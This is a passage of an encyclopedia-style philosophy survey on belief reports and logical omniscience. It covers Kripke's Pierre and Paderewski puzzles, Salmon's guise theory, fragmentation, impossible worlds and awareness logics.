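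The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected to the last explanation. He understood Salmon to mean that speakers know that "Lois does not realize that Clark Kent is Superman" is literally false and use it to hint at something true. But speakers plainly think it is literally true. Salmon agrees that it would be incoherent to explain why speakers think a sentence is true by claiming that they think it is false. He proposes instead that speakers mistake what a sentence suggests for what it literally means. For example, "Jane became pregnant and she got married" suggests that the pregnancy came first. Somebody who knows that the wedding came first may call the sentence false, although order is arguably not part of the meaning of "and".

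This answers Schiffer, but it doesn't explain how the practice could have arisen. "Can you pass the salt?" now works as a request without anyone thinking about it, presumably because people once worked out the request from the literal question. We have no evidence that people ever understood belief reports as Salmon does and then worked out how the person holds the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests instead that ordinary speakers don't clearly distinguish what someone believes from how she believes it, so they might convey both without realizing that their words express only what she believes. This could be right, but it is a conjecture about speakers' psychology.

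David Braun holds the same view of what reports mean but gives up the idea that they convey information about guises, because he doubts that ordinary speakers are sophisticated enough to convey it. In his view, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" already suggest different things when they stand alone, and this is enough to make the reports containing them seem to differ in truth value. But we also use reports to predict what people will do. If someone tells us that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong, we expect her to ask Clark for help moving heavy boxes, but she never does. Salmon can say that the report misled us by what it conveyed about her guise. That explanation isn't available to Braun, who has written several further papers on how reports explain and predict behavior.

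Mark Crimmins and Perry, both contextualists, try to respect ordinary judgments instead. They agree that there is one content, but say that a report also tacitly refers to one of Lois's ways of thinking of the man, and that which one it refers to usually depends on the name used. Similarly, "It is raining" seems to concern some place, although no word in it stands for one.

Critics reply that what a sentence expresses should always be traceable to something in the sentence. In the right circumstances, a person might use "2 + 2 = 4" to let a friend know that she is going to the store, but the sentence does not express that. If tacit references need no basis in the words, it is hard to explain why it doesn't. Some philosophers of language still defend such references, while others look for a word that can introduce the guise.

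Mark Richard proposed that "believes" expresses different relations in different conversations, much as "I" refers to different people. On his view, a belief report is true if its words properly represent one of the believer's thoughts by the standards of the conversation. In most conversations, "Superman is strong" properly represents one of Lois's thoughts, but "Clark Kent is strong" does not.

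Sider (1995), in *Three Problems for Richard's Theory of Belief Ascription*, and Soames both criticized this theory. One problem for it comes from confused speakers. Suppose Lois points to a picture of the villain Lex Luthor and says "Superman believes that he is evil", meaning that Superman knows Luthor by sight. She then says "Clark Kent believes that he is evil", meaning that Clark has read about Luthor in the papers. Because Superman and Clark are the same man, she has set two incompatible standards for what "he" may represent in his thoughts. No thought meets both, so the theory makes even "Superman believes that he is identical to himself", said of Luthor, false. Richard answered that when standards conflict, a report is true if it is true however we resolve the conflict. Michael Nelson has objected that this still makes some intuitively true reports false.

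Respecting ordinary judgments may be impossible anyway, as an earlier case of Richard's suggests. Sally is on the phone to Bill when she sees a steamroller heading for a man in a phone booth. She does not realize that the man is Bill. She waves at him frantically, and Bill tells her that a woman is waving at him and believes that he is in danger. Sally takes his word for it and tells him, "The person waving at you believes that you are in danger." This seems true. But Sally is the person waving, so "I believe that you are in danger" should also be true when she says it, and she would deny it. Here "the person waving at you" and "I" stand outside the belief clause, where nobody expects substitution to fail.

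In 1983 Richard concluded that Sally is wrong about her own belief and that we should explain away our judgments about Lois in the same way. He later argued that the standards shift between Sally's two remarks. But Sally thinks she is talking about two different women and has no reason to notice a shift. The case weakens the complaint that only Salmon and his allies have to explain away what people find obvious, though it does not prove that reports mention only contents.

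### Pierre and Paderewski

Kripke's puzzle about Pierre is harder to dismiss as a mistake about exchanging names, because it never substitutes one English name for another. When Pierre speaks only French, he assents to "Londres est jolie". He later learns English in an ugly part of London and assents to "London is not pretty". He still assents to the French sentence because he thinks "Londres" and "London" name different cities.

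By disquotation, Pierre's French assent shows only that the French sentence "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true. To report the belief in English, Kripke adds the translation principle that if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it is true in the other language. So Pierre believes that London is pretty. His English assent needs no translation and implies that he also believes that London is not pretty.

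Kripke considers every way of denying Pierre one of these beliefs. We cannot say that Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, because he repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he has not changed his mind. Nor can we say that he never believed it. In France he was just like Marie, who also speaks only French and says "Londres est jolie". If Pierre's move could show that he never had the belief, whether Marie has it now would depend on whether she ever moves to England.

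It is also hard to deny that Pierre believes London is not pretty. If an electric shock erased his French and all his memories of France, he would be exactly like his neighbors, who do believe this. Losing memories could hardly give him a new belief, so he presumably held this one before the shock. Denying both that he believes London is pretty and that he believes it is not pretty combines the difficulties of each denial.

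If we say Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, he seems to contradict himself, but he is not being illogical. In Kripke's words, "He lacks information, not logical acumen." Suppose instead that in France Pierre had said only that if New York is pretty, London is pretty too, and that he now also believes London is not pretty. These beliefs entail that New York is not pretty, but Pierre cannot draw this conclusion because, for all he knows, "Londres" and "London" name different cities. From his point of view, the inference would be a fallacy. He can use logic to work out what follows if the cities are the same, but he needs more information to learn that they are.

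In another version, the contradiction is in our own account of Pierre's beliefs. Suppose that Pierre, like his neighbors, seldom leaves their district and declines to judge the whole city. He then withholds assent from "London is pretty", and converse disquotation implies that he does not believe that London is pretty. But his assent to the French sentence still implies that he does. Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, shows that a version of this reasoning almost exactly parallels the opening steps of the argument about Lois, except that one of Pierre's sentences is in French.

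The puzzle can arise even if Pierre associates the same things with both names, so pointing to different associations does not solve it. Suppose that he has never seen London and knows it in French only as the capital of "Angleterre" and the site of "le Palais de Buckingham". Later he learns in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He can still take the cities to be different if he also takes the countries and the palaces to be different. Kripke sees no convincing reason to think that a theorist could always avoid this problem by describing London without using any names.

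Kripke thought that refusing to translate "Londres" was desperate, and it creates further problems. We would have to say that Pierre believes that Londres is pretty, which is not quite English. We would also have to leave words other than names untranslated. A person who has seen rabbits in England and "lapins" in France might suspect that they are two similar species, so "lapin" would be untranslatable too.

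The puzzle can arise even with one name in one language. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of Paderewski the Polish prime minister. Because he doubts that politicians are musical, he wrongly concludes that there were two men with the same name, and he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". It follows by disquotation alone that Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and believes that he had none.

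Kripke argues that we cannot settle what Peter believes by saying that "Paderewski" has become ambiguous for him, though not for us. When Peter knew only about the pianist, he used the name as many other people do, and we could report his belief in our own words. The same would be true of his later use if we ignored the earlier one. We still have to decide how we may report his beliefs now that he uses the name in both ways.

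### How the theories read the puzzle

A Fregean will say that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre, so he believes two thoughts that do not contradict each other. This may describe Pierre's mind correctly, but Kripke insists that it doesn't answer his question, which was whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. To answer it, a Fregean must say which of Pierre's senses our word "London" stands for when we report his beliefs. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmon describes a solution in a Fregean spirit that accepts that "Londres est jolie" means that London is pretty but denies that "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" means that Pierre believes that London is pretty. He finds this implausible because it rejects an elementary piece of translation.

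A contextualist can say that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in one conversation and false in another. When we are discussing Pierre's life in France, "London" represents what he thinks under the name "Londres", but when we turn to his life in England, it represents what he thinks under the name "London". This account works better for Pierre than for Sally, because people who tell his story know about both names and can tell when they switch between them.

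Salmon gives the guise theorist's answer that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not. Salmon argues that a normal speaker of French correctly takes "Londres est jolie" to mean that London is pretty, and that people who assent sincerely to a sentence do so because they believe what they take it to mean. Pierre is a normal speaker of French and assents sincerely, so he believes that London is pretty. The same reasoning applies to his English. Like other naive Russellians, Salmon therefore rejects both converse disquotation and the premise that a rational person never has contradictory beliefs.

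Salmon says that Pierre's contradiction is a transgression but that his circumstances completely excuse it. On the revised norm, Pierre has done nothing wrong and needs no excuse, because he believes the content and its negation in different ways. If we keep the norm that mentions only contents, he breaks it blamelessly, as a careful driver might break a speed limit because of a faulty speedometer. Pierre is blameless on both accounts, but they differ on whether a perfectly rational believer could be in his position.

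Salmon's argument assumes that there is a definite content that Pierre takes the French sentence to express, which Kripke doubts. Kripke thinks that in such cases our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs may break down, and with it the notion of an assertion's content. He compares the puzzle to the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), which any theory of truth has to deal with. Kripke says he has no firm belief about the solution, but Salmon thinks Kripke favors treating "Pierre believes that London is pretty" as neither true nor false.

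Kripke gives another example from Hebrew, which has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah". A speaker who does not know that they name the same country may accept a sentence with one and reject it with the other, which seems to show that we cannot exchange the names in a belief report. But suppose we translate the report into English, where both names become "Germany", and then translate it back using the other name. If translation preserves truth, we can exchange them. Since the same ordinary principles both prove and disprove that the names can be exchanged, Kripke thinks it would be foolish to draw a conclusion about substitution from either argument.

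### What makes two guises the same?

The revised norm forbids believing a content and its negation under the same guise, so it needs an account of what counts as the same guise. The simplest account, on which each sentence is its own guise, would leave the norm forbidding nothing. "Superman is strong" and "Superman is not strong" are different sentences, so nobody would ever believe a content and its negation under the same guise.

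We must therefore compare the parts of a guise, such as how it presents the man and how it presents being strong. Pierre's case also supports this. He can say, mixing his languages, "Londres is pretty but London is not", and Salmon accepts that he then believes that London is pretty and not pretty. This single belief has a contradictory content, and to see why it is blameless, we have to notice that parts of its guise present London in two different ways.

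If the parts are words, the norm forbids little more than accepting a sentence and its negation in the same words. A person who said "Jones is a doctor but not a physician" would not violate it, though Kripke rightly remarks that he should be able to see his inconsistency without further information. Peter would violate it merely because he uses the name "Paderewski" both times. Individuating the parts by words is therefore too fine for the doctor case and too coarse for Peter's. Richard accordingly holds that the believer's internal representations, rather than public words, matter in a case like Peter's.

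This still leaves the question of what makes two internal representations the same. Perry came to distinguish belief states by their role in a person's mental life, roughly what produces them and what they lead her to think and do. If every difference in role makes a difference in guise, the norm is again too weak, because accepting a content leads to different behavior from rejecting it. Someone who does both would therefore always do so under two guises.

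Salmon defines guises so that a fully rational person who takes conflicting attitudes to a content must be taking it under different guises. If we already know that Lois is rational, we can infer that she has two guises, but we can't then use her guises to show that she is rational. Salmon also says that someone who meets an object again takes it in a new way if she thinks it is a different object, or even if it might be a different one for all she knows. This is more promising, because it makes sameness of guise depend on whether the believer takes it for granted that she is thinking of the same thing. Lois, Pierre and Peter don't take this for granted, so they can have conflicting attitudes without being irrational, but someone who knows that doctors are physicians does take it for granted and has no such excuse.

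But the revised norm makes it too easy to escape criticism. Imagine a man who wonders, for no reason, whether the Paderewski he read about on Monday is the Paderewski he read about on Tuesday, in the same book. He accepts that one was musical and denies that the other was. He has two guises and so obeys the norm, but his thinking is plainly flawed. We can criticize him only for doubting without reason that they are the same man. The norm about contradictions therefore depends on another norm, about when it is reasonable to allow that one may be thinking of two things rather than one.

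Schiffer's most serious objection concerns people who know that two guises present the same thing. Floyd, for example, knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Like most of us, he believes that Lois does not realize that Clark Kent is Superman and that she does realize that Superman is Superman. If belief reports specify only contents, Floyd believes a content and its negation. Schiffer holds that a rational person can do this only if she thinks her two guises present different things, but Floyd knows that his present the same man.

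Salmon can answer that Floyd has two guises for the whole content, because he accepts it in one set of words and rejects it in another without realizing that they mean the same thing. That fits Salmon's definition of a guise, but it makes Floyd's excuse different from Lois's. Lois is missing a fact about a man that she could not learn by reflection. Floyd already has all the facts about the man, and if Salmon's theory of content is correct, he could discover his contradiction by reading philosophy. It is therefore no longer clear that he lacks information rather than acumen.

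## Do beliefs distinguish contents that are true in exactly the same circumstances?

Guise theorists who build contents out of objects and properties can still distinguish "2 + 2 = 4" from "Equilateral triangles are equiangular", since only one of these is about triangles. On the coarser theory that a content is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, the two sentences have the same content, so anyone who believes one believes the other. This consequence seems false of most people. But possible worlds have been very useful to logicians, linguists and economists, and defenders of the theory have several explanations of why this consequence only seems false.

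### Belief as a set of open possibilities

The standard version goes back to the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. A person's beliefs exclude some possible worlds and leave others open. She believes A if A is true in every world that her beliefs leave open. If B stands for "she believes that", and wRv means that world v is compatible with what she believes in world w, then:

BA is true at w if and only if A is true at every v such that wRv.

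Suppose Ana thinks it is raining in Lisbon and has no opinion about the wind. Her beliefs leave open some worlds where it is raining and windy and some where it is raining and calm. It is raining in all of them, so she believes that it is raining. It is windy in only some, so she believes neither that it is windy nor that it is not.

Several consequences follow from this definition:

- She believes every logical truth, because a logical truth is true in all possible worlds and therefore in all her open ones.
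- She believes every logical consequence of what she believes. If A entails C, then C is true wherever A is true. So if A is true in all her open worlds, C is too.
- She has the same attitude to any two necessarily equivalent sentences. If A and C are true in the same worlds, one is true in all her open worlds exactly when the other is.
- She never believes a sentence and its negation, provided that her beliefs leave at least one world open. If they left none open, she would believe everything, since there would be no open world in which anything was false.

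On this account, everyone is logically omniscient. The usual theory of credences has a similar result. If P entails Q, the axioms of probability require a person's credence in Q to be at least as high as her credence in P. Logically equivalent sentences entail each other, so she must have the same credence in both.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that these results follow from what belief is, and Bjerring and Tang (2023) set out his reasoning in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. On his account, roughly, we believe P when we are in a state that, under ideal conditions, we would be in only if P were true, and would be in because P, or something that entails P, was true. Similarly, if a fuel gauge's needle reaches a certain mark only when the tank is at least half full, it also reaches that mark only when the tank is at least a quarter full. A state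 that indicates P therefore also indicates whatever P entails. Necessary truths hold whatever state we are in, so we can't fail to believe them.

### The cases against it

First-year students can accept the basic axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The axioms plausibly entail the theorem, so the possible-worlds account implies that the students believe it. On a related account of information, we learn something by ruling out worlds in which it is false. Since the theorem is true in every possible world, mathematicians would have learned nothing from its proof.

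Likewise, anyone who believes that all woodchucks are woodchucks must believe that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs, even if no one has told her so.

Some logicians reject the rule that lets us infer A from "not not A" and argue that it has counterexamples. Inattention can't explain this, since they have thought about the rule much more than most people who accept it. If the rule is valid, the possible-worlds account implies that they believe it is valid anyway.

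If we read B as "it follows from what she believes that", these results would be fairly harmless, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would still have no account of belief itself. Whether omniscience is an ideal that people ought to approach is a separate question.

Defenders of the account can also question the evidence against it. Schwarz notes in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe that someone says she doesn't know the twelfth digit of pi, complains about her change after miscounting it, or makes a stupid move in chess. We don't directly observe that she fails to give a necessary truth a credence of 1. A theory has to explain her behavior, but perhaps it can do so without denying that she believes the necessary truth.

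Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. It is obviously reasonable for him to look. But standard decision theory gives him a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including the answer. He could then learn nothing from the note, and even the small effort of looking would be a waste.

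### Is ignorance of mathematics ignorance about words?

Stalnaker distinguished the content that a sentence expresses from the fact that the sentence expresses that content. The content of "All woodchucks are whistle-pigs" is necessary, but the fact about the sentence is contingent, since "whistle-pig" could have been a name for guinea pigs. On his view, a person who doubts the sentence already believes its content but doesn't know that the sentence expresses it. Her beliefs leave open worlds in which "whistle-pig" means something else, and the zoologist rules them out. This view is quite plausible, because the zoologist seems to teach her something about a word.

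Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a harder case. It is true either in every possible world or in none. Stalnaker must therefore say that a mathematician who wonders whether it is true is wondering whether the sentence expresses the content that is true in every world or the one that is true in none. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that she knows what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean and how the grammar combines them. She seems to know what the sentence means and to doubt only whether it is true.

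Stalnaker can reply that the mathematician may understand every part of a complex sentence without knowing which set of worlds the whole expresses, in the way that someone can understand every turn in a list of directions without knowing where they lead. But then a dictionary or a language teacher could not cure her ignorance "about words." She needs a proof or a counterexample, just as she would if her ignorance were about numbers.

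The logician who rejects double-negation elimination is also a difficult case for Stalnaker. He has to say that she is wrong about what certain sentences containing "not" express. But she argues by describing cases in which she thinks the rule fails, and she does not think she is reporting how people use the word.

Hartry Field, another American philosopher, objected that impossible beliefs can affect behavior that has little to do with language. A person who thinks he can trisect a 60-degree angle reaches for a compass, while a person who thinks a certain map needs more than four colors reaches for colored pencils. Neither belief is true in any possible world. Different attitudes to sentences seem unlikely to explain why these people pick up different tools.

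Elga and Rayo answer a similar objection about Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension. Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that this belief made his system inconsistent. Frege's mistake was about extensions, not language. Elga and Rayo suggest that he had the belief because he had the dispositions that go with it. Most of these involved language, such as being ready to assert certain sentences and reason from them, but that does not make the belief about language. This answer seems right for very abstract beliefs, but it helps less with the compass and the pencils, because using them does not seem to be a linguistic disposition.

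Stalnaker himself saw that ignorance about words could not be the whole explanation. Suppose he knows that each axiom in a system of logic expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules of inference preserve this property. These are contingent facts about sentences, and they entail that every theorem expresses a necessary truth. If he believes every consequence of what he believes, he knows this about each theorem, but he wrote that "of course I know no such thing."

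### Several bodies of belief in one mind

In 1982, David Lewis, who also defended the possible-worlds account, described a mistake of his own. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. There is no possible world in which all three beliefs are true. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been in separate fragments that he had never put together. Each fragment was consistent, and each guided him in different situations. Philosophers call this view fragmentation.

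On the usual version, a person believes something if at least one of her fragments includes it. She can then believe that it is raining, and that the match will be canceled if it is raining, without believing that the match will be canceled, if the first two beliefs are in different fragments. So she need not believe everything that follows from several of her beliefs taken together.

But fragmentation alone doesn't let her distinguish equivalent contents. Each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so a fragment that includes one content includes every content true in the same worlds. She also still believes all the consequences of any single belief. This is a serious limitation, because combining premises is often easier than seeing what follows from them. A student can have all the axioms of arithmetic in mind at once and still not see that a remote theorem follows.

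Elga and Rayo add that a person may have information available for one task but not another. Suppose two people try to fill in the first four letters of an English word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them finds the answer. The other has the information available when someone asks her whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but not when she is looking at the blanks.

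Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table. Each row describes a kind of situation and gives the probabilities that guide her in it. She acts rationally if she does what is best by the probabilities in the row for her current situation. In the row for working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind, the claim that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling has a low probability, but it would be absurd to infer that she thinks it is not a word. Elga and Rayo therefore ascribe beliefs to her according to how well those beliefs match the behavior that the whole table predicts, rather than reading them off single rows.

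The table also helps with a problem about obvious inferences. It would be irrational for Watson to have more confidence that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, but we don't want to require him to see every consequence, however remote. With a single set of credences, we can't require the first without the second. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then respecting each step means that

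cr(A₁) ≤ cr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ cr(Aₙ),

where cr(A) is his credence in A. So his credence in Aₙ must be at least as high as his credence in A₁, even if the connection between them takes a hundred steps to see. With a table, we can instead require him to respect each obvious step only in situations where he has the relevant sentences in mind.

In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that wins £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

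((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson at first thinks that it might well be true. Failure to combine several beliefs can't explain this, since there is only one sentence to consider. Elga and Rayo explain it by saying that he gives some probability to worlds in which words like "and" and "or" do not work in the standard way. When he attends to "S" and "not-W", he learns that "S and not-W" is true exactly when both are true. When he attends to the next larger part, he sees that "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when it is sunny. He then sees that the second half is true only when it is windy and not sunny, so he declines the bet.

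Elga and Rayo thus turn an inference from one premise into an inference from two pieces of information, one about whether a sentence is true and one about how its connecting words work. A person can hold these in separate fragments. But the explanation works only if logical ignorance is ignorance about words, so it faces the same difficulties as Stalnaker's view.

Bjerring and Tang argue that omniscience also arises within each fragment. Suppose a logic student believes, in a single fragment, that two sentences P and Q are true and that whenever two sentences are true, so is their conjunction. In every world that this fragment leaves open, "P and Q" is true, as is "Q and (P and Q)", and so on. If the fragment also includes the rules for "not" and "if", the consequences soon become too complicated for any student to recognize, but the fragmentation view still implies that she believes them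 all in that fragment.

Elga and Rayo could reply that the student does not have the longer sentences in mind. Bjerring and Tang find it unclear why she wouldn't, since she has in mind all their parts and the rule for combining them. Another reply is that people never have a general rule and its premises in the same fragment. But then we could not count on the student to infer "There are many fountains in Rome" from "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome". A more moderate reply is that no fragment contains the general rule, only particular applications of it. Bjerring and Tang call this ad hoc, since logic students learn such rules in their first year.

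Elga and Rayo's own model avoids the result by leaving out Watson's knowledge of general rules. It gives him information about a connecting word only as it applies to sentences he is attending to. The problem is that a set of possible worlds cannot represent the difference between having a rule and having applied it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach that starts from how thinkers process representations. On that approach, a student could know the premises and the rule and still have to work out the conclusion.

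### Are the judgments unreliable?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson questions the evidence. He thinks that we judge many sentences by heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead us. One of his examples is "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox". Most people accept it but reject "Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen". Yet "vixen" just means "female fox". If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, swapping the two expressions cannot make a true sentence false.

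Williamson's explanation is that we judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a good answer to "Why A?". "She is a female fox" helps someone who doesn't know the word "vixen", but the reverse explanation replaces familiar words with a less familiar one. We then mistake an unhelpful explanation for a false one. Williamson argues that giving the two sentences different contents to fit this judgment is what statisticians call overfitting, making a model so flexible that it fits even the errors in the data. Williamson (2025) makes the same objection to theories based on judgments about what is essential to a thing.

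In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (Fine and Williamson 2026), Williamson debates Kit Fine, a leading defender of finer distinctions, and uses the words "furze" and "gorse", two names for one prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds right, but it sounds silly if the last word is changed to "furze". Fine agrees that the two words have the same meaning. But he holds that the pair "furze" and "furze" has a feature that the pair "furze" and "gorse" lacks, because it is a rule of the language that the same word applies to the same things. The two sentences could therefore differ in meaning even though "furze" and "gorse" don't. His reply doesn't seem to help with the vixen, because the two sentences about Vera contain the same expressions in a different order.

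So Williamson has a good case that some judgments about "because" are mistaken. He extends the idea to belief, arguing that the principle of disquotation, by which we infer belief from assent, and its converse are also heuristics, and that Kripke's puzzle about Pierre shows they can lead to contradictions. When a schoolgirl does not assent to Fermat's Last Theorem, we conclude that she does not believe it, but perhaps we are wrong.

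This weakens the evidence from belief reports, but it does not explain Watson's behavior. We don't need to decide how to use the word "believes" to see that he does well to look at Moriarty's note. If he already had the answer in a form he could use, he would not need the note. Williamson would have to add that Watson has the answer only under a guise he cannot use, or borrow an explanation from Stalnaker or Lewis.

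Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, accuses Williamson of the opposite mistake, underfitting, which means keeping a simple theory by ignoring good data. "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" seem to say different things, even though they are equally simple, use equally familiar words, and don't contain "because" or "believes". The explanation that works for "vixen" does not apply here, because neither sentence is harder or less helpful than the other.

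Berto adds that people usually correct the well-known errors of reasoning once someone explains them. For example, many people judge it more likely that a woman called Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, but they normally accept that this is impossible once they see why. It is much harder to persuade anyone that "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" say the same thing. This is some evidence that they say different things, though not proof, since some visual illusions persist even when we know that they are illusions.

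Williamson can reply that the difference is in what we are talking about. "Mary is either guilty or not guilty" seems to be about Mary, and the same sentence with "John" seems to be about John. He considers this difference a feature of discourse that we wrongly project onto the contents the sentences express. Fine answered that the sentence about Mary is true either because she is guilty or because she is innocent. Either would be a fact about Mary, so the difference is not only in the words.

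A defender of coarse contents could also say that we take one content under two guises. Berto (2025), in *Saying the Same Thing*, replies that endless pairs of necessarily equivalent sentences say different things even though guises make no relevant cognitive difference. If so, guises cannot explain why the sentences seem to say different things. But this argument is about what sentences say, so it doesn't by itself refute the possible-worlds account of belief. Nearly everyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes that 3 + 3 = 6, just as the account predicts. A conclusion about belief requires the further premise that what a person believes is what the sentence says. Berto adds that even a successful argument would not be a catastrophe for possible-worlds semantics.

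### Can a content have more than one negation?

Some defenders of the coarse theory argue that finer contents lead to a contradiction. M. J. Cresswell raised this objection in 2002 against theories that give contents a sentence-like structure, although he was one of the first to develop one. Stalnaker had suggested a similar objection in 1996 to theories that add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it the objection from Booleanism, after Boolean algebra, in which each element has exactly one complement.

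1. Suppose that C and D are different contents but are true in exactly the same possible worlds.
2. The negation of a content is true exactly when that content is false, and nothing more needs saying about what negation does. So for each content there is just one content that is true exactly when it is false.
3. C and D are false in the same circumstances. So not-C and not-D are the same content.
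4. If not-C and not-D are the same content, so are their negations, not-not-C and not-not-D.
5. Not-not-C is true exactly when C is, so it is the same content as C. Likewise, not-not-D is the same content as D.
6. So C and D are the same content, which contradicts the first step.

A similar argument starts from the idea that the content of "A and B" is the one content that is true exactly when A and B are both true.

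The argument depends mostly on its second step, that the negation of a content is the only content true exactly when that content is false. Almost everyone agrees that the negation is true in exactly those circumstances. But the claim that no other content is true in exactly those circumstances is already very close to the claim that contents true in the same circumstances are identical. A defender of finer contents has no reason to accept it unless she is convinced that negation is entirely a matter of truth conditions.

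If she rejects it, she has to say what else determines the negation of a content. Berto proposes that a content consists of a set of possible worlds and a topic, and that negation changes the set but not the topic. "Grass is not green", for example, is about the same thing as "Grass is green". The negations of "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" then differ in topic, even though neither is true in any possible world, so the third step fails. Negating either of them again restores the original content, so double negation works as before.

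## How finely can a logic of belief distinguish equivalent contents?

Berto's proposal lets "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" have different contents, but anyone who makes contents finer than sets of possible worlds has to decide how fine to make them, which philosophers call the granularity problem. If contents are just sets of worlds, believers are logically omniscient. But if every sentence has its own content, a person could believe that it is windy and rainy without believing that it is rainy and windy, which hardly seems possible for someone who understands both sentences.

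We talk about contents partly because different sentences can express the same content, and we lose this if contents match sentences one to one. But people with limited time and attention miss even easy inferences, so a psychologically realistic logic may need to distinguish contents very finely.

We can't simply rank notions such as "knows" and "because" by how finely they distinguish contents, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Lois knows that Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum if and only if she knows that the sentence "Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum" is true, since she knows how truth works. "Because" does distinguish these two contents. The sentence is true because Clark loves the museum, but he does not love the museum because he loves the museum. "Knows" also distinguishes contents that "because" does not. Lois may know that Clark is in New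 York without knowing that Superman is, but if Clark is there because he loves the museum, so is Superman. So the right fineness for "knows" or "believes" may be wrong for other notions.

A logic of belief can be both too weak and too coarse. Neighborhood semantics represents a person's beliefs as a list of sets of possible worlds, and she believes a sentence if the set of worlds where it is true is on the list. She can then believe "A and C" without believing A, because the list may include the set for "A and C" and not the set for A. But equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so she can't believe one without believing the other. Berto and Özgün (2023) reject a logic of this kind for that reason in *The Logic of Framing Effects*.

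### Impossible worlds

One way to draw finer distinctions is to add impossible worlds. On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, these are worlds where the laws of logic fail. Hintikka's rule for belief stays the same, but some of the worlds a person's beliefs leave open may now be impossible. A student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may leave open an impossible world where the axioms are true and Fermat's Last Theorem is false, in which case she does not believe the theorem.

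The hard part is choosing which impossible worlds to add. Suppose that any list of sentences counts as a world, and that exactly the sentences on the list are true there. One such list contains "It is windy and rainy" but not "It is rainy and windy", so a person who leaves that world open can believe the first without the second. Any collection of sentences could then be exactly what somebody believes, so the logic would no longer constrain belief.

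David Lewis described the problem in a letter to Graham Priest. He found himself reasoning about subtly impossible situations and rejecting suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but he did not understand what distinguished the two. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring makes the distinction precise by describing a reasoner of modest ability. He borrows Mark Jago's idea that someone can be rational if she can reason by certain rules and does so as far as her resources allow. Bjerring's reasoner knows a stock of sentences and anything she can infer from them by applying one rule of logic once. If her stock contains only "(A and B) and C", she knows C, but she may not know A, which takes two steps to infer. A world is blatantly impossible if a single step exposes a contradiction in it, and subtly impossible if exposing one takes more steps.

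A logic for such reasoners should include subtly impossible worlds and exclude blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds can meet these three conditions together:

- It includes some impossible worlds.
- It includes no partial worlds, which leave some sentences undecided.
- It includes no blatantly impossible worlds.

The reason is roughly this. Consider an impossible world in which, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. Some chain of easy steps leads from sentences that are true there to a contradiction. If the conclusion of the first step is not true there, its negation is, and one step exposes the contradiction. So unless the world is blatantly impossible, that conclusion must be true there. The same applies to each later conclusion, until the world contains an open contradiction. Allowing the reasoner two or three steps at a time would not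 help, because a longer chain would have the same effect.

We could allow partial worlds instead. A partial world can make the axioms of arithmetic true and leave a remote theorem undecided. But it can also make "A and B" true and leave A undecided, and someone who treats that world as possible misses a very easy inference. If we require every world to contain the result of each easy step, it will also contain the results of a hundred steps, and believers will again be logically omniscient. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, add an account of reasoning over time, so that what a person believes depends on her cognitive resources as well as on which worlds there are.

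Credences raise a separate difficulty. Elliott (2019) argues in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that if we add impossible worlds to a probabilistic model, then under weak assumptions most of the contents we can construct from them are in an important sense inexpressible.

### Lists of sentences

In 1987, as Berto and Özgün describe, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a simpler device. They started with Hintikka's omniscient believer, but called her beliefs implicit. They then added a list of the sentences she is aware of, meaning those she has in mind. She explicitly believes a sentence if and only if she implicitly believes it and it is on her list. Logics of this kind are called awareness logics.

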